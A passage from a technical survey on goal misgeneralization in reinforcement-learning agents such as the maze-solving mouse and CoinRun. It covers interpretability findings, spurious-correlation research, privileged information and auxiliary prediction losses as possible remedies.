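They then patched these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure is a control for the patch's effects unrelated to the cheese.

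The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set this activation, in channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. An accompanying blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that this worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less well elsewhere. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

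Their "cheese vector" is the network's activations with cheese present minus its activations without cheese, recorded with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. Random changes of similar size made the mouse incoherent, so subtracting the vector did more than damage the network. But adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to head for the cheese.

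The researchers suggest in their blog post that the vector may encode "there is cheese at this spot". Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would change nothing because the network already detects the cheese well. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in nearly the same place, which is what they found.

This result is a problem for the simple idea that an agent neglects the intended goal because it detects that goal too weakly. A stronger cheese signal made no difference in the maze agent, whereas a stronger coin signal always has more influence on the decision in the toy agent from the first section. Supervision during training might still work, because later layers could adapt to the stronger signal, but poor detection of the cheese is probably not this agent's problem.

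In the blog post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, another researcher looked for the fault nearer the output. In the last convolutional layer, high activity in channel 121 makes the mouse go up. Among mazes where the mouse was at a fork and this channel was highly active, the path to the cheese led up in 99.5% when the cheese was in its training region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path led up in only 39%, but the mouse still went up in 95%. Channel 73 behaved almost the same way for "right".

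To test whether the channel caused the behaviour, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse up. It is weaker evidence about goals. A mouse that starts at the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so removing an upward push would help almost any mouse there.

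Together, these studies suggest that several components each influence which direction the agent moves, and that later layers add up these influences. In training, they reliably lead the agent to the cheese. Elsewhere, some lead it toward the cheese and others toward the corner. The agent represents the cheese and uses that representation, but the proxy, the corner, often has more influence on where it goes.

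The training levels may explain why the maze agent represents the cheese while the CoinRun agent seems not to represent the coin. The cheese's position varied within a small region, so the maze agent had to locate it to finish the maze. The CoinRun agent could collect every coin just by running to the end of the level.

### When training learns a feature but underweights it

Image classifiers also often learn the intended feature and then give it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses the Waterbirds dataset, where a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. The paper reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst.

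After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. The researchers then froze the network, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Since the rest of the network had not changed, it must already have contained the information about the birds.

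A network trained only on images where the background matched the type of bird still learned to represent the birds themselves. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. However, the network had already been trained on a large general image collection and may have learned about birds from it.

In another experiment, the networks had no such head start. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which was the shortcut, and a harder picture in the bottom half, which was the intended feature. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the intended feature when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse when it showed a car or a truck. When the halves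 agreed in only 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered the intended feature well even for cars and trucks.

The intended feature is most likely to be missing when it correlates perfectly with the shortcut and is much harder to learn than the shortcut. CoinRun seems to meet both conditions, since the coin is always at the end of the level and covers only a few pixels, while running right requires hardly any vision.

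Noise matters as well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a simple network with two linear layers, where the label y depends on an intended feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ depends on the label:

y = x₁β + ε_core

x₂ = yγᵀ + ε_spu

Here β and γ are fixed coefficients, and the two ε terms are random noise with standard deviations η_core and η_spu. In the test setting, x₂ contains only noise. The best solution on the training data gives the intended feature a share α of the weight and the spurious feature the rest:

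α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The intended feature gets 4/5 of the weight if the core noise is 1 and the spurious noise is 2, but only 1/5 if the noise levels are swapped. In the second case, a new last layer has to amplify the learned mixture about fivefold to recover the label, which also amplifies the useless spurious part. Ye and colleagues prove that retraining the last layer comes close to the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but has much higher error when the core noise is much larger. In their experiments with noisier intended features, ordinary training left the network with worse features for retraining than it had before.

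In fully confounded training with a correct reward, neither feature has any noise, so the formula gives 0/0 and doesn't determine the split between them. The theory is more informative when people judge whether the intended goal was met and sometimes make mistakes. If a proxy predicts their judgments better than the intended feature does, the agent may learn the intended feature poorly.

A probe used early in training could also miss a feature that the network learns later. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial data and found that they learned the intended feature more slowly when shortcuts were simpler or correlations were stronger. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even at a 99% correlation.

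Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the shortcut and the intended feature. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights from the shortcut neurons. The shortcut remained in the representation even after the network had fully learned the intended feature, so finding a proxy inside an agent does not show that the agent pursues it.

### Whether ease of extraction predicts use

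A network may represent both the intended feature and a shortcut, yet still rely on the shortcut. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that language models with little pretraining already represented grammatical features but relied much more on superficial ones. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that which feature a model uses depends on how easy each one is to extract and how much evidence the training data contains against the shortcut.

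They measure ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL). They divide a labelled dataset into blocks, train a classifier on the blocks so far, and charge it for its predictions on the next block. The charge for each label is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. A classifier that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 pays 1 bit, and one that gives it 0.99 pays about 0.014 bits. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon becomes accurate and the total is small. The relative ease of the intended feature is then

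MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature),

and a higher ratio favours the intended feature.

In one experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned to ignore the shortcut when 0.1% of the training examples contained the shortcut alone. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contained the shortcut alone. It could detect equal first and last numbers but did not rely on them when the shortcut was absent. Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in pretrained language models that judged whether sentences were grammatical.

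In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test using a reward instead of labels. They trained the language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The model earned reward for positive text if the rating was above six, and for negative text otherwise. The shortcut was the word "review", which appeared only in prompts with high ratings when training was fully confounded.

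When the intended feature and the shortcut always occurred together in training, models did better on prompts that separated them if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. The model relied on the easiest intended feature without any counterexamples. For it to rely on harder ones, about 1% of training prompts had to contain the shortcut alone in one task, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces.

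The counterexamples taught the models not to respond to the shortcut alone, but in most tasks the models still did badly on prompts with only the intended feature. Cruz and colleagues left out training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only runs that had learned the basic task.

This is the best evidence so far for supervising representations, because the reward was correct, the training was confounded, and ease of extraction predicted what the model learned to follow. But it is a correlation across tasks, and a task about counting spaces differs from one about ratings in many other ways. A causal test would make the *same* feature easier to extract without changing the training data, then check whether the model starts to follow it.

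### Looking for goals inside networks

Probing for a goal is harder than probing for an object's position. Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal's location and the agent's plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through a grid described in text. Their probes read the activations at a few formatting tokens just before the model began to reason, and predicted what was in each square.

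On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified 39.1% of the squares and a small neural network 75.7%. The model's map was coarse, but even on 15 × 15 grids the probe's best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps dropped from about 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to predict. A researcher who probed only after the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model had never represented the goal clearly.

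About 58% of the model's wrong moves in the real grids were optimal on the maps the probe decoded. But across all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded maps and about 87% on the real grids, so the decoded maps described the model's behaviour less well.

In preliminary experiments, patching a single layer at the formatting tokens, where the probes had worked, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token right before the answer. The probes may have read a copy of the information that the model does not use to choose its moves, or the model may store the information so redundantly that changing one copy has no effect. A supervision loss applied where a probe works best may therefore improve that copy without changing the moves.

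Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tried to read goals from weights instead of activations in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Neither type of classifier did better than chance. They argue that a goal has no recognizable signature because networks can implement it in so many ways.

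That is too strong a conclusion from this experiment. In a network with a hidden layer, reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so raw weights are an awkward input for a classifier. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might be due to the classifiers. If the two tasks call for different answers on some inputs, we could probably tell the networks apart easily by running them on those inputs. The experiment is a good reason not to expect a goal detector trained on some networks to work on others, but it is not evidence against probing one agent's activations for the position of a coin.

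Another of their arguments applies to any probe. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow object in the maze, a probe for "cheese" will succeed whether the mouse represents cheese or only something yellow. Experimenters should therefore test the probe with other yellow objects present.

### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

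If no layer represents the coin in an easily readable form, training has to add that representation. An auxiliary loss that predicts the coin's position is the obvious choice, as long as the labels come from levels where the coin and the end wall are apart. Another option is to preserve features before training on the reward can displace them. Ye and colleagues propose learning some features without labels, freezing them, and then training the rest of the network as usual. When the intended features were noisy, this improved accuracy by as much as 4.5 percentage points over the best alternative they tested.

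If a probe can decode the coin only with difficulty, an auxiliary loss may still help by making the coin easier to extract. Results from Lovering and colleagues and from Cruz and colleagues suggest that the experimenter should compare how easily the coin and the proxy can be extracted, since a model can rely on the easier feature even when both are easy to extract.

If the coin's position is easy to decode from the agent's activations, but patching that representation does not change the action, adding a loss for predicting the position will help little. The extra output layer can already predict the position well from the existing activations, so the loss starts low and barely changes the encoder. Designers instead need to change how the agent chooses actions, either by retraining the last layers on a few levels where the coin is not at the end or by forcing the decision to pass through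 a concept bottleneck.

The maze agent needs a remedy of this kind too, although it uses the cheese. Its cheese signal is strong enough that adding to it had no effect, so designers would have to weaken whatever pushes it toward the corner or give the cheese more weight when the two conflict.

Retraining only the last layers of an otherwise frozen copy of the agent is also a useful diagnostic and takes little compute. If the copy goes for the coin, the features were good enough and the original agent weighted them badly. If it doesn't, the features may not represent the coin, or may represent it in a form that is hard to use, and probes of the earlier layers can help show which. The levels used for these diagnoses, like those used to choose λ, should not come from the final separating test.

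## Choosing what to supervise: privileged information and its limits

If an agent's network doesn't represent the coin, an auxiliary loss needs labels for the coin's position, which the game engine can supply without manual labeling. Researchers have studied information available only during training since at least 2006, mostly to speed up learning. Whether it can also change which goal an agent pursues depends on where it enters the training and which situations the labels cover.

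### Learning with a teacher

Vladimir Vapnik proposed learning from such extra information in 2006. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed the idea and renamed it learning using privileged information. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. Their method uses triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is information that a teacher provides for each training example but that the classifier doesn't receive after training. In a biopsy example from Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), *Learning Using Privileged Information*, the input is an image, the label is whether the tissue is cancerous, and x* is a pathologist's written report. There is no time to consult a pathologist during surgery, so the classifier has to work from the image alone.

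Vapnik and Izmailov's argument is about how fast a support vector machine learns. This classifier separates two classes with a boundary. If some boundary makes no errors on the ℓ training examples, the uncertainty about the classifier's error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ. Otherwise it shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ, so the classifier needs 100,000 examples to reach the precision it would have reached with about 320. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that learning is slower in the second case because the machine must also estimate a "slack" for every example, which measures how far the example violates the boundary. If the boundary has N coordinates, the machine has to estimate N + ℓ unknowns from ℓ examples. A teacher who supplied the exact slacks would restore the fast rate. Real teachers don't know the slacks, but a report that a sample is borderline makes its slack easier to estimate.

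In this theory, a classifier is good if it makes few errors on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. If the coin and the end wall always coincide in that distribution, a classifier that relies on the coin is as good as one that relies on the wall, and the teacher can only help the classifier find one of them sooner.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, extended the idea to any kind of classifier with a method called generalized distillation. It first trains a teacher network to predict y from x*. The teacher then gives every training example a soft label, which is a probability for each class. Finally, a student network that sees only x learns from both kinds of label:

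student loss = (1 − μ) × error on the true labels + μ × error on the soft labels

The weight μ sets how closely the student imitates the teacher. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also considered having the student predict x* from x, which is what an auxiliary loss does. They called this naive because predicting a medical report from an image is probably harder than detecting cancer. This objection is weaker for a coin, whose position is only two numbers.

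They tested distillation in four simulations with 50 input numbers and 200 training examples. The table shows the accuracy on new examples.

| Privileged information | Student without it | Student with distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the boundary, when labels are noisy | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Inputs without noise | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| The three inputs that matter, the same for all examples | 89% | 97% | 98% |
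| The three inputs that matter, different for each example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

In the third simulation, the teacher's information changed which inputs the student relied on, so this result looks the most promising for shaping goals. But the other 47 inputs did not predict the label, so a student without a teacher could have learned to ignore them from more data. The fourth simulation is closer to the problem of finding a coin that can appear anywhere on the screen. The student gained nothing from the teacher in that simulation, but it was a linear classifier and could not have represented the right rule.

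Distillation fails under fully confounded training for a simpler reason. Suppose the teacher sees only the coin's direction, while the student sees both the coin and the end wall. The soft labels then depend only on the coin, but the wall predicts them equally well on every training example, so the student can imitate the teacher perfectly by following the wall.

The original support-vector method, SVM+, has the same problem. Lopez-Paz and colleagues cite a proof that learning with privileged information is a special case of weighting some training examples more than others. If the coin and the wall are on the same side in every example, no weighting can separate them.

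### Does privileged information help at all?

Even the gains in learning speed are in doubt. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) found in *Learning Using Privileged Information* that, with enough validation data, a classifier could learn the weights of its training examples directly and outperform SVM+. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the best-known experiments and found other explanations for the gains.

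In the first of the four simulations, distillation's advantage was large with 200 training examples (95% against 87%), small with 1,000 (95% against 94%) and gone with 2,000. Another original experiment used handwritten digits, with sharp images for the teacher and blurred ones for the student. Training stopped after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues let all the networks keep training, the advantage quickly disappeared. The original comparison also left out the teacher's training, which took 50 passes of its own.

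Provodin and colleagues also examined TRAM, a network with two output heads on a shared set of features. One head receives the privileged information as an extra input, and its errors train the shared features. The other head doesn't receive it and makes the predictions after training. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it did equally well when they replaced the privileged information with zeros, so the benefit came from the architecture.

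Finally, they tried both methods on four real datasets, with ten training runs each. The first two rows of the table give a ranking score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two give accuracy in percent. The teacher keeps its privileged information during the test.

| Task | No privileged information | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
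| Detect heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Identify hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Identify smokers or drinkers | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teachers' scores show that the extra information was useful, but neither method transferred that benefit to a network that had to work without the information. Provodin and colleagues do not claim that transfer is impossible, and the experiments used small networks on tabular data rather than agents that see images. Their results still suggest two controls for a trial of coin supervision. First, one group of agents should have the same extra output head but train it on meaningless targets, such as coordinates shuffled between frames. Second, the agents without supervision should train until they stop improving.

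A plausible explanation for TRAM's failure, which also matters for agents, is that the head that trains the shared features already receives the privileged information as an input, so the features don't have to contain it. An auxiliary loss instead makes the privileged information a target that the network has to predict from its own features.

### A privileged critic

In reinforcement learning, the simplest use of privileged information is to give it to the critic, whose estimates of future reward are needed only during training. The actor receives only the information it will have in use. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the environment's state without changing the average direction of the actor's training updates.

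The proof relies on one identity. Let h be the history of what the agent has seen and done, i the privileged signal, a an action, and Q the expected future reward. Then

average of Q(h, i, a) over i, given h = Q(h, a).

Suppose a reward is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and the actor can't see which. An ordinary critic values going left at 0.5. A privileged critic, which can see where the reward is, values going left at 1 when the reward is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, which also averages 0.5. Since the actor has the same history in both cases, its expected update is the same with either critic. The privileged signal can make the estimates less noisy, but the objective is still the expected reward.

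This result is discouraging for the coin problem. If running right and reaching the coin earn the same reward in training, giving the critic the coin's position doesn't make the actor prefer the coin. The theorem doesn't cover an actor and critic that share an encoder, as in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, because the critic's errors then change the actor's features too. But if the critic receives the coin's position as an input, its errors do little to train the encoder to find the coin.

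Ebi and colleagues tested their method on twelve tasks, with 20 training runs each, and measured the reward per episode. On most tasks, the method learned faster or reached higher rewards than an ordinary critic, but the ordinary critic did best on one task and all methods did about equally well on another.

They also propose choosing among privileged signals before training by testing whether a signal helps predict future reward beyond what the agent's history and action already predict. In one artificial environment, the agent saw two of five state variables, and the reward depended mostly on two others. The test favoured signals that contained those two. A critic with four well-chosen variables did slightly better than one with all five, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

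This criterion would give the wrong answer if used to choose a goal. When the coin is always by the end wall, knowing its position doesn't improve a prediction of reward from a history that already shows the wall. The test would reject the coin as redundant, even though it is the goal the designer wants the agent to pursue.

### A privileged teacher

A second approach trains a teacher policy that sees the simulator's true state, then trains the agent to imitate it. Its known weakness is the imitation gap, which arises when the teacher's actions depend on something the agent can't see. A teacher that knows which drawer holds the key opens that drawer immediately, so an agent that imitates it never learns to search. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that imitation can fail to find a near-optimal policy even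 in a class of problems that other methods can solve. It also identifies a condition on the environment under which imitation is efficient. The analysis covers the resulting policy's reward and the data and computation needed to find it.

CoinRun has little of this gap, because the coin is usually visible once the player gets near it, but it has the same problem as distillation. Even a teacher that pursues the coin runs right on every training level, so a student can copy all its actions by heading for the end of the level.

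The teacher is more useful on levels where the coin is not at the end, because its actions there show the student what to do without anyone having to supply a reward. But this only works if the teacher pursues the coin. A teacher trained on the full simulator state also receives the player's distance from the end of the level, so it can learn the same proxy as the student. A designer could avoid this by withholding that distance from the teacher or by programming the teacher to go to the coin.

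### Predicting the privileged state

The third use comes closest to the auxiliary loss described earlier. The Dreamer algorithm learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on episodes simulated with that model. The ordinary version predicts the next observation. In *Informed POMDP*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023) trained it to predict the next privileged information instead, and called the result the Informed Dreamer.

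They prove that a summary f(h) of the agent's history is sufficient for optimal control if the agent can update it step by step and if it predicts the reward r and the next privileged information i′ as well as the whole history does:

p(r, i′ | h, a) = p(r, i′ | f(h), a).

A summary is "sufficient" if some policy based on it earns the highest possible reward in that environment. In confounded training, a policy that runs right and one that seeks the coin can both earn that reward. A summary with information about only the wall can satisfy the condition even when i′ includes the coin's coordinates, because those coordinates can be predicted from the wall.

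The Informed Dreamer learned faster in many environments but did worse in some. Lambrechts and colleagues warn that the privileged information may include irrelevant variables that are hard to predict.

In a follow-up, *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the training objective. The encoder received only the ordinary observation, so it often lacked the information needed to model the privileged target accurately. They concluded that the older algorithm doesn't benefit from more information in its target, and suggested that its gains may come from leaving out irrelevant details. The new version has a second encoder that receives the privileged information during training and guides the encoder the agent will use. With five training runs per environment, it matched or outperformed both older versions of Dreamer in all but four environments,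 but took about 20% longer to train.

*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Scaffolder, an algorithm that uses privileged sensors in almost every part of training. The critic, the reward estimator, a second world model and a second policy that explores all receive the sensors' readings, and the agent's own representation is trained to predict them. Hu and colleagues tested Scaffolder on ten simulated robot tasks, such as jumping hurdles without sight. They measured success rate, reward or, for a robot monkey, the number of branches it swung from. Scaffolder easily outperformed earlier methods and often did about as well as robots that kept the extra sensors. Hu and colleagues expect training the representation to predict the privileged readings to help when the agent can infer them from what it sees, which is true of a coin on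 the screen.

These experiments with critics and world models measured reward, success or speed of learning on tasks where the reward defined success. None tested which of two goals an agent had learned when both earned equal reward in training. They show that predicting privileged state can improve an agent's competence, but in a misgeneralizing agent that could just mean pursuing the wrong goal more skilfully, such as by running past the coin. The next section covers auxiliary-loss experiments that did measure goal choice.

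### When the label is confounded too

A label's name doesn't determine what a network learns from it. The blog post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model trained to distinguish code from prose, where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model classified them by language. The training labels were named "code" and "prose", but labeling the examples "Spanish" and "English" would have divided them in the same way.

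Coin coordinates have the same flaw if an output head can predict them by finding the end wall. A small linear example, which is only an illustration and not a model of a real agent, shows what it takes to fix this. Let c be the direction of the coin and w the direction of the wall, each +1 for right and −1 for left. The representation is a single number,

z = ac + bw.

The agent runs right when z is positive and left when it is negative. A label head predicts the coin's direction as vz.

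In training, c = w, so z = (a + b)c. Representations with the same positive value of a + b earn the same reward and have the same label loss, which is zero when v = 1/(a + b). A representation of the coin alone (a = 1, b = 0) therefore does as well on both measures as one of the wall alone (a = 0, b = 1). More label training on the same levels would not change that.

Now add frames, single images of the game, in which the coin and the wall are independent and each is equally often on the left and the right. The agent gets no reward for these frames, only the coin label. The average squared error of the label head is

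(va − 1)² + (vb)²,

because c² and w² are always 1 and the product cw averages zero. This error is zero only if va = 1 and vb = 0. The first condition means that v isn't zero, so the second forces b = 0. The representation can now contain only the coin, and since the agent acts on nothing else, it goes to the coin.

The wall-only representation's average error depends on the share f of independent frames in the label data. With v = 1, its error is 2 on independent frames and 0 on confounded ones, so the average is 2f, which is only 0.04 when f is 2%. Training might leave an error that small uncorrected, just as it might leave a proxy policy in place when few levels distinguish the goals. But labelled frames are easy to produce, so a designer can make f large.

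### When the network has room for both features

The one-number representation makes the problem too easy, because it can represent the coin only if it stops representing the wall. A real network can represent both, so the part that chooses actions can still use the wall even though the label head does not.

Suppose the representation contains sc and w, so that the coin has strength s and the wall has strength 1. A linear action head that starts from zero and learns by gradient descent on the confounded levels will put a share

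s² / (s² + 1)

of its weight on the coin, counting weight times strength as in the first section's toy agent. That is 50% for s = 1, 80% for s = 2 and 90% for s = 3. At 50% the coin and the wall cancel out when they conflict, and above 50% the agent goes to the coin.

Supervision therefore has to make the coin strong enough relative to the wall, and the same toy model can show how far an auxiliary loss would achieve this. Suppose the wall has strength 2, as in the first section, and the encoder is trained with a label head that starts at zero and predicts the coin's direction as vsc. In gradient descent with small steps, s grows in proportion to v and v in proportion to s, so s² − v² stays constant. On independent frames, the head puts no weight on the wall, and training stops when vs = 1. The results below are for an encoder that then stays fixed while the action head learns on the confounded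 levels.

| Coin strength before | Coin strength after | Coin's share of the action before | Coin's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 50% | 51% |

The loss strengthens a faint coin signal tenfold but barely changes one that is already strong. It stops strengthening the signal once the label is predictable, and in the first two rows the agent still runs right whenever the coin and the wall conflict. Giving the auxiliary loss more weight would only make it reach the same point sooner. Scaling up the label would work better. If the head had to predict 10c instead of c, a coin signal that started at 0.1 would reach a strength of about 3.2 and account for 71% of the action's weight.

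If every frame is confounded, the label head uses both features, and training multiplies their strengths by the same factor, leaving the coin's share unchanged. The label loss falls to zero here too, so a designer cannot tell from a low auxiliary loss whether the supervision has favoured the coin. In a real network, the reward would also keep changing the encoder, and nonlinear layers could behave quite differently.

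The choice of label matters as much as the choice of frames. Using the player's coordinates, the distance to the end of the level or the full simulator state as labels would strengthen the features that running right depends on. Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent had to predict its partner's position, the feature its proxy relied on.

### Using new situations without new rewards

Research on image recognition supports the need for independent frames. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) trains two models with different biases, such as one for shape and one for texture, and lets each learn from the other's predictions on unlabelled images. When the aim is to avoid a shortcut, the paper assumes that the shortcut fails on those images, because otherwise nothing in them could contradict it.

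In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) studied the harder case in which a shortcut predicts every training label. They altered standard datasets such as Waterbirds to make the correlation complete, so a model could reach perfect training accuracy using only the shortcut. Their method trains several output heads that all fit the training labels, and penalizes them for making related predictions on unlabelled images from the test setting. One head may then learn the shortcut and another the intended feature, and a little extra information is enough to choose between them. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) similarly trains models to disagree on new data, and reports that earlier methods did no better than ordinary training when the correlation was complete.

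Tie training, a related method for language models, adds pairs of equally good options to the training data. The blog post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* describes a proof that a model trained on preferences gives high weight to a spurious feature when that feature correlates strongly with what people value. The added pairs reduce this weight. If the options in a pair differ only in the spurious feature, the model has to learn that the feature doesn't matter, much as the term (vb)² removes the wall in the linear example.

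In CoinRun, a designer can generate thousands of frames with the coin in random places and read the coin's coordinates from the game engine. But this conflicts with the first section's rule that supervision must not add levels where the coin is away from the end. The comparison can still be fair if both groups of agents see the same extra frames, neither group acts or earns reward in them, and only the labels differ, with one group getting the true coin coordinates and the other getting shuffled ones. Any difference in goals would then be due to the labels.

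### ACE on CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used new levels without new rewards on the coin problem itself. Its agent, ACE, began with the usual training levels. It then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from the original training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

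A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and pick the right one, which takes a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two hypotheses.

On 50,000 test levels, ACE got the coin 71.70% of the time and the prudent version 65.42%. The standard agent got it 59.13% of the time, hardly more often than a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped (55.50%). With so many levels, chance differences between them could account for only a fraction of a percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level where the standard agent, with the coin behind it, kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while ACE went back for the coin.

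This is good evidence that an agent can learn to seek the coin without any reward from levels where the coin is out of place, but weaker evidence about how it learns to. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper gives one success rate per agent, with no measure of variation between training runs. It also lacks a control agent trained for the same 100,000 steps on the new levels with "go right" as its reward, which would show how much of the gain came from practice on those levels. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't separate the levels where the agent died on the way from those where it ignored the coin.

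ACE also changed the reward the agent trained on, whereas an auxiliary loss changes only the representation, so ACE's success can't be credited to supervised representations. It does show that unrewarded frames can contain enough information to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, provided that someone specifies which of the two matters. With coin coordinates as an auxiliary target, the designer specifies this in advance by labeling the coin.

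## Adding prediction targets to an agent's training

Unlike ACE's new reward, an auxiliary loss for predicting the coin's position can affect the agent's choices only through the layers that the prediction and the decision share.

### What the extra head changes

Suppose a CoinRun agent's encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers z. An action head with weights u turns z into an action. A label head with weights v predicts the coin's horizontal position y as v·z, which multiplies each number in z by its weight and adds the results. If the loss is the squared error, gradient descent changes z in proportion to

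(y − v·z) v,

which is the prediction error times the label head's weights. The loss therefore moves z only in the direction that the label head reads, and stops once the prediction is right. It never changes u. Only the reward does that, and if the agent already earns full reward without the coin, u can stay as it is.

Some proxies, such as always running right, need hardly any information from the image, because an action head usually includes a constant b that it adds whatever the image shows. Let c be the coin's direction (+1 for right, −1 for left), s its strength in the representation, and u the head's weight on it, and suppose the agent runs right when usc + b is positive. In training c is always 1. If u and b start at zero, gradient descent raises u s times as fast as b, so the coin's contribution, us, is s² times the constant's. When the coin is on the left, the agent still runs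 right unless s is at least 1. A loss on the encoder cannot remove b. The linear example in the previous section, where coin labels forced the agent to go to the coin, left this constant out.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied how such updates shape features over time. Their agent estimates the future reward from each state as V = Φw, where each row of the matrix Φ holds one state's features and w holds the head's weights. It learns by moving each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The features then change at the rate

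α (R + γPΦw − Φw) wᵀ,

which is again an error times the head's weights. Here α is the learning rate, R the expected reward in each state, γ the discount, and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's policy. If rewards are rare, the agent can predict almost zero everywhere by shrinking w, and then the features almost stop changing. Additional heads can keep them changing.

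With a very large number of value-predicting heads, fixed random weights and no reward, the rate becomes −(I − γP)Φ, where I is the identity matrix. All patterns in the features then fade, but at different speeds. A pattern that one step of movement only rescales by a factor λ (an eigenvector of P) fades at the rate 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.99, a pattern with λ = 0.99 keeps 82% of its size after 10 units of time, while one with λ = 0.5 keeps 0.6%. The features end up representing whatever changes slowly as the agent moves.

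For an agent that runs to the right, the slowly changing feature is probably its progress through the level, which is what the proxy depends on. The theorem covers an idealised case, and the features developed differently when Lyle and Rowland let the heads learn too. Still, nothing in the theory implies that training favours a feature because the designer cares about it, so a label has to single that feature out.

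### Attaching the loss to the actor or the critic

The prediction loss also has to train the right network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. When the actor and critic had separate encoders instead of a shared one, the actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. That information helps the critic predict future reward, which depends on the level.

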